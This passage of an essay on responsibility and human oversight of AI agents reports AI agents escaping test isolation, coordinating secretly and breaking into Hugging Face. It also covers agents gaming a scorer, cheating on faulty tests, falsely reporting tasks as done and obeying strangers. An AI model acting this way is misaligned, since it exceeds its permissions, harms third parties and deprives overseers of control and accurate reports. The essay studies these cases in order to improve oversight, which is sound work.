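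A relational theorist would notice that the victims in the suit, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never bought a Tesla or agreed to its warnings, so what Tesla told its customers about staying alert was no answer to them. The victims' lawyers also accused Tesla of withholding crash data, which an expert they had hired eventually recovered from the car. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. If the lawyers were right, the company wronged the families a second time by withholding what they needed to understand the death. The percentages of fault don't cover that second wrong, because they concern only what happened before the crash.

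The Uber and Tesla cases both involve a distracted person in a car that was partly driving itself, but Uber was not prosecuted, while Tesla lost a jury trial. Much of the difference comes from the type of proceeding. A prosecutor chooses whom to charge, while victims can sue everyone who may have been at fault and make them produce evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The test consisted of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have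 because it wanted to see what they could do.

Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw an early warning in late May, when an agent used an improvised message board and went online. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the security team's repair incidentally wiped the board. The leaders who handled that incident did not understand the board's significance, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had built a new board, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before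 the break-in.

The research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

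California sued OpenAI in November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored signs of agents escaping in the preceding weeks, and that it withheld information from state investigators. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, after disclosing only 27 publicly. The state relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It seeks court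 orders to stop the practices, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

For an individualist, this is a strong case for tracing. People at OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards and the monitoring, even though OpenAI says that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". They only had to foresee that agents would get out of their isolation, not that they would attack Hugging Face in particular. They could foresee this because agents had already got out before. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would rule out the defence that the agents acted autonomously. Other labs have the same problem, but that does not make OpenAI's risks more reasonable.

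Blaming particular people is harder, because the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who restarted the tests in July each knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI as a company knew all of it, or could have put it together, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible in the way List proposes. California names only two OpenAI organisations as defendants. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, in an earlier suit over the safety of ChatGPT, also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, and included claims of negligence and strict liability. An individualist would want to know what Altman himself knew and decided.

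Relational theorists can point out that assessing each agent separately would miss how the agents influenced each other. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to join, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. The agents divided up the work and had conventions for vetoing each other's plans, so they were more organised than List's crowd of pedestrians, though they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. None of this moves responsibility from OpenAI to the swarm, but it suggests that testing agents one at a time is not enough and that OpenAI's duty of care covered how they would influence each other.

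The relational view also explains why OpenAI's openness did not settle the matter. Accountability requires somebody else who can insist on an answer, as a court can. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders read over a thousand transcripts, but it did so on its own terms. It set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information, and their agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. A coalition of state attorneys general had also demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

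California's suit may do less for those who were hacked, because civil penalties would go to public funds. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets on Hugging Face. The company might need to sue separately to recover its costs.

### Agents that take orders from strangers

OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there was little doubt about which organisation should answer for the attack. *Agents of Chaos* examines the more common situation, where different parties hold these roles. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make AI assistants misbehave in a live laboratory. Each assistant had an *owner*, who configured it and could change its permissions, and a *provider*, the company behind the underlying model. *Non-owners* could talk to the assistant by email or chat but had no authority over it. The developers of OpenClaw, the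 free open-source program that ran the assistants, were a further party.

The eleven case studies include assistants that obeyed non-owners, disclosed private information and accepted an impostor as their owner. The owner is part deployer and part user. Owners chose what their assistants could access, so they seem the obvious people to hold responsible. But the assistants could rewrite their own operating instructions during a conversation, so an owner's careful settings might not last. In several cases, an assistant also reported that it had finished a task when it had not. An owner who relied on such a report would have an excuse, but a weaker one after learning that these reports are unreliable.

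An individualist would put most of the blame on a stranger who tricks an assistant into doing damage, and some on an owner who gave it unlimited access for no good reason. A relational theorist would add that owners who let an assistant deal with members of the public owe them something, such as a way to reach a human. *Agents of Chaos* leaves the division of responsibility open and calls on lawyers and policymakers to work on it.

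*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers an AI agent that hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. A courier who does not know what is in the parcel lacks criminal intent and is normally innocent. Ordinarily the person who sent the courier is guilty instead, but an AI agent cannot be guilty, and its user may have asked only for something legal. The paper proposes strict liability for both users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge. This is reasonable for users, who choose to give an agent a credit card and a goal, but it could also punish the courier, who knew the least about the crime and was least able to find out.

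Civil courts could divide the damages by percentage, as the jury did in Miami. But a stranger who tricks an assistant may be impossible to trace, leaving the victim unable to collect the stranger's share, as with a bankrupt deployer. The owner or the provider would have to cover that share only under joint and several liability, and only if they were also at fault.

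## What each view implies for human oversight of AI

Human oversight is meant to prevent AI systems from doing damage, whereas courts divide the losses afterwards. On the individualist view, responsibility depends on what each party controls and knows, so an organisation should choose an overseer and give that person enough control and knowledge to do the job. On the relational view, responsibility also depends on people's relations to each other, so other people need ways to question the overseer, report errors and insist on changes.

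### Meaningful human control

The idea of *meaningful human control* became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, because a commander can be formally in charge of a system without being able to influence it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise definition in 2018, building on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, apply their two conditions to cars:

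- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer, so a car without a steering wheel could meet both. Steering is also not enough for meaningful control, because a driver who is steering lacks it if the car reacts too fast for the driver to follow.

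Whether a system tracks human reasons depends on which reasons count. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to a driver's immediate reasons, such as wanting to merge now, but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the appointment agent responded to the clerk's wish to clear the backlog, but not to the hospital group's reason for having a booking system, which is to get patients the care they need.

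A system could also track bad reasons. If the hospital's managers cared only about waiting-time targets, a system that served those targets would track the managers' reasons and still harm patients. Baum and colleagues discuss Veluwenkamp's answer that the system must track the reasons people *ought* to act on. But everyone has a reason to want patients to be safe, so tracking that reason would not show who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make some reasons especially theirs. This makes tracking partly relational, whereas tracing is closer to the individualist view because it depends on finding a person with the right knowledge.

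### The duty to close control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat meaningful human control as one remedy for a broader problem, the *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if its actual control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without this ability can still emulate it by behaving as if it had it.

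On this view, the control gap depends on risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to unacceptable risk, but a careful, sober driver who hits somebody because she was blinded by the sun does not. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, so an appointment agent that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks may still not be safe enough.

Designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who make a system's operation possible have a *duty of moral control* to close such gaps. They can breach it before anyone gets hurt. If it is unacceptably risky to let the agent cancel urgent scans unchecked, the hospital group is at fault from the first day, even if the agent makes no mistakes for a year. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a gap:

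- Turn the system into a moral agent.
- Give its operators meaningful human control.
- Add safety barriers, which either prevent an accident or limit the damage from one.
- Restrict where and how people may use the system, through law or self-regulation.

Only the second option relies on an operator to correct the system's mistakes. The account fits the individualist view well, because each party's duty concerns risks that it can reduce. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are too quick to infer that a risk is acceptable from the fact that an accident is blameless. A driver may be blameless for an accident on a road that its designers made far too dangerous. Whether a risk is acceptable should depend on what everyone involved could have done about it, which may be much more than the driver could have done.

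### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty. As the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the rule, providers must design high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight during use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
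- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign overseers who have the necessary training, authority and support. These rules closely match the individualist view, since they are meant to give one person the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

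The duties are not yet in force because the EU has approved the Commission's proposal to postpone them. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a product. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but it may not include an agent that only reschedules appointments.

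It is also hard to tell whether an overseer meets the standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. A hospital can easily prove that its staff attended a course, but to find out whether they would notice a wrong cancellation, it would have to insert some into their work and count how many they caught.

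### How often overseers catch errors

Researchers have run this kind of test in medicine and hiring, with discouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points.

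Experienced people are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they are still often misled. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

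In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races. People chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice from a simulated AI. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Participants were free to ignore the advice, so formal authority to override a system does not guarantee that people will use that authority.

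These experiments don't show how often overseers fail at work. The participants were not responsible for real patients or applicants, which may have made them less careful. But the researchers planted many errors, and people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. None of the three studies involved an agent that takes hundreds of small actions in a row, which is probably harder to supervise than a system that gives one recommendation at a time.

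An overseer who catches a fifth of the errors is still better than none, unless the overseer's presence persuades an organisation to deploy a system it would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that oversight policies have this effect on governments. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. This seems a better rule than Article 14's list of abilities, because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation and doesn't assume that a trained person will be vigilant.

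### Setting the terms before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues think people should do less of their oversight while an agent is running. The owner of their hypothetical secretary agent would save little work if she had to approve every message, but she would miss the harm to a particular student if she only glanced at weekly totals. Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of supervision into planning a task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. With AI agents, monitoring becomes the weakest part, so more effort has to go into planning and learning.

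In *anticipatory oversight*, the owner first writes a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content. She might include:

- a purpose, such as answering routine correspondence;
- a limit on the agent's authority, such as a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
- a consideration for unclear cases, such as the importance of supervising students; and
- a trigger for asking her, such as a second declined request from the same student.

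The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the owner checks the agent's records for patterns and revises the agenda. She may discover priorities she never thought to write down, for example when she sees that students have lost more meetings than journalists have.

The agenda also helps establish who must answer for a failure. If it left out something the owner's role required, or she never inspected the records, she is at fault. If the agenda was good but the software did not follow it, the provider must answer. If everything worked as it should but someone was still harmed, the owner owes that person an explanation, in line with Kiener's strict answerability. The first rule is individualist, while the last is relational, as is the idea that the agenda should reflect what the owner owes to her students and colleagues.

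The proposal covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave out shared supervision and institutional owners, so a hospital group would need something more. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can end up being kept only for show. Someone who reads an agent's records may also trust its explanations too readily, just as the doctors trusted ChatGPT. Baum and colleagues accept that current systems may not be able to follow and explain an agenda reliably, and recommend postponing high-risk deployments until systems can.

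### Letting other people question the overseer

A relational design gives the people affected a way to reach someone who can change things, which would help close Vallor and Vierkant's vulnerability gap. European data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them.

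A right to contest decisions can help one person without changing the system. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. From 2017, some people challenged their debts at a tribunal and won, because the method had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, but it kept using the method until late 2019. A complaints channel therefore needs to come with a duty to check whether other people have the same problem.

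Incident reviews can improve human oversight if they bring together people who each know part of what happened. At OpenAI, for example, the team that saw an early warning and the leaders who restarted the tests before the Hugging Face break-in did not combine what they knew. Suppose fifty hospitals use the same appointment agent and each finds one false duplicate a month. Each hospital may attribute the error to bad luck, but a lab that receives all fifty reports can see a fault in its model.

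Outside auditors can find problems that everyone inside an organisation has stopped noticing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can choose lenient ones. An individualist could support audits simply because they reveal what a company knew. But audits make a company accountable only if someone outside it sees the findings and can impose consequences.

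### Overseeing groups of agents

Relational designs have the strongest experimental support where agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone.

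Vaid then kept the same models and the same rule against cheating, but put the agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic checker labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the checker had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Telling agents that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96%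 to 68%.

Among 68 agents that worked alone and read a sentence explaining how code gets accepted, 30 cheated without a bad example to follow. So whoever designs the checker has a lot of control over what the agents do, and an individualist should hold that person responsible for it.

Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Still, testing agents one at a time would have missed a serious risk in every OpenAI model Vaid tested. This supports the causal relational claim, that others influence how an agent acts, but not the constitutive one. An individualist can say that each agent was already easily influenced, and that testers will discover this only by showing agents each other's work.

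Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Organisations could apply the same idea to other shared records. For example, if several hospital agents can see which cancellations went through, no cancellation should be marked as a success until someone has confirmed that it was right.

### Keeping a record of who contributed what

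When many components work together, investigators also need a record of how they produced the result. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that every agent system should keep such a record while it runs. Reviewing an agent's add-on skills one by one is not enough, because skills that each pass a safety review may still break a rule in combination.

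Their measure of a party's causal contribution is

*κ* = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if that party's decisions were removed).

Suppose the hospital group let the agent cancel scans unchecked, and this raised the chance of an urgent scan being wrongly cancelled from 1% to 4%. The group's contribution is then 3 percentage points. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. Otherwise, its share is zero. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have prevented the gap, for instance through certification or monitoring.

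The first two parts correspond to the individualist's control and epistemic conditions, and the institutional remainder is closer to Young's view. But the formula fails when several parties are careless at once. In the case of the three skipped checks, each party's contribution is zero, as it is under the but-for test, so all the responsibility passes to institutions. Investigators could avoid this by applying the NESS test to the same records.

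Records can also provide early warnings. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to estimate from the first part of an agent's run how likely it was to fail. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a search that did not match the task. It typically appeared a quarter of the way through the run and came with an estimated failure risk of 51%. This is promising, but the monitors were trained to predict task failure rather than harm. An agent that cancels the wrong scan may finish its task without any sign of trouble.

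### Two designs for the appointment agent

At the hospital group, an individualist would name an overseer who can change what the agent is allowed to do, perhaps the head of scheduling. The overseer's first job would be to make the clerks' checks manageable. Suppose the agent proposes 200 cancellations a day, five of them for urgent appointments. A clerk who must confirm all 200 will probably start approving them out of habit. If the software blocks only the five urgent ones until the clerk has opened each patient's record, the clerk has time to think about them.

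The block should depend on the urgent label in the booking system, not on how uncertain the agent is, because an agent that mistakes a follow-up scan for a duplicate may be very confident. The overseer should also test the arrangement by adding false duplicates and counting how many the clerks catch.

A relational design would also involve the patient, who may know something the clerk and the agent don't, such as that her doctor asked for a second scan. If the hospital group messages her before it releases her slot, and includes a number for someone who can restore the booking, she can call to correct the mistake. This would not protect patients who can't read the message or don't see it in time, so it should not replace the block on urgent cancellations.

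The group would also test its agents together. If a second agent offers free slots to other patients, it might give away a wrongly cancelled scan slot within minutes, and correcting the first agent's mistake would then harm someone else. Holding each cancelled slot for a day would prevent this. Reports of wrong cancellations would go to the lab and to the other hospitals that use the agent, and a patients' representative would join the reviews.

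The block has the best support because it relies less on a person's attention. The patient's message and the shared reviews have much less evidence behind them, although both would be easy to try. The hospital group could use both designs, and an individualist would not object to the additions if they made patients safer.

### Scapegoats and neglected duties

Naming an overseer makes it easy to find someone to blame. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a guide based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that users of AI agents can become "liability sponges" who absorb the blame for failures others caused. It says an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it does, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. If the hospital group named the clerk as overseer, the clerk might have none of these, and the clerk's signature would protect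 the managers without making patients safer.

An organisation can reduce this danger by letting overseers stop the system without penalty and refuse the role if they lack the time or authority for it. It should also record those refusals, because managers who have read them can hardly claim that nobody knew about the problem.

Data & Society wants builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. This is fairer to users, but it could leave each organisation waiting for the other to act. The lab may assume that the hospital group is counting false duplicates, while the group assumes that the lab would have told it if the number were high. Their contract can prevent this by assigning each task to a specific role, setting a date for the first report and naming a deputy to cover absences. Both organisations would still share the duty to prevent wrong cancellations, but each would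 know whom to call if a report did not arrive.
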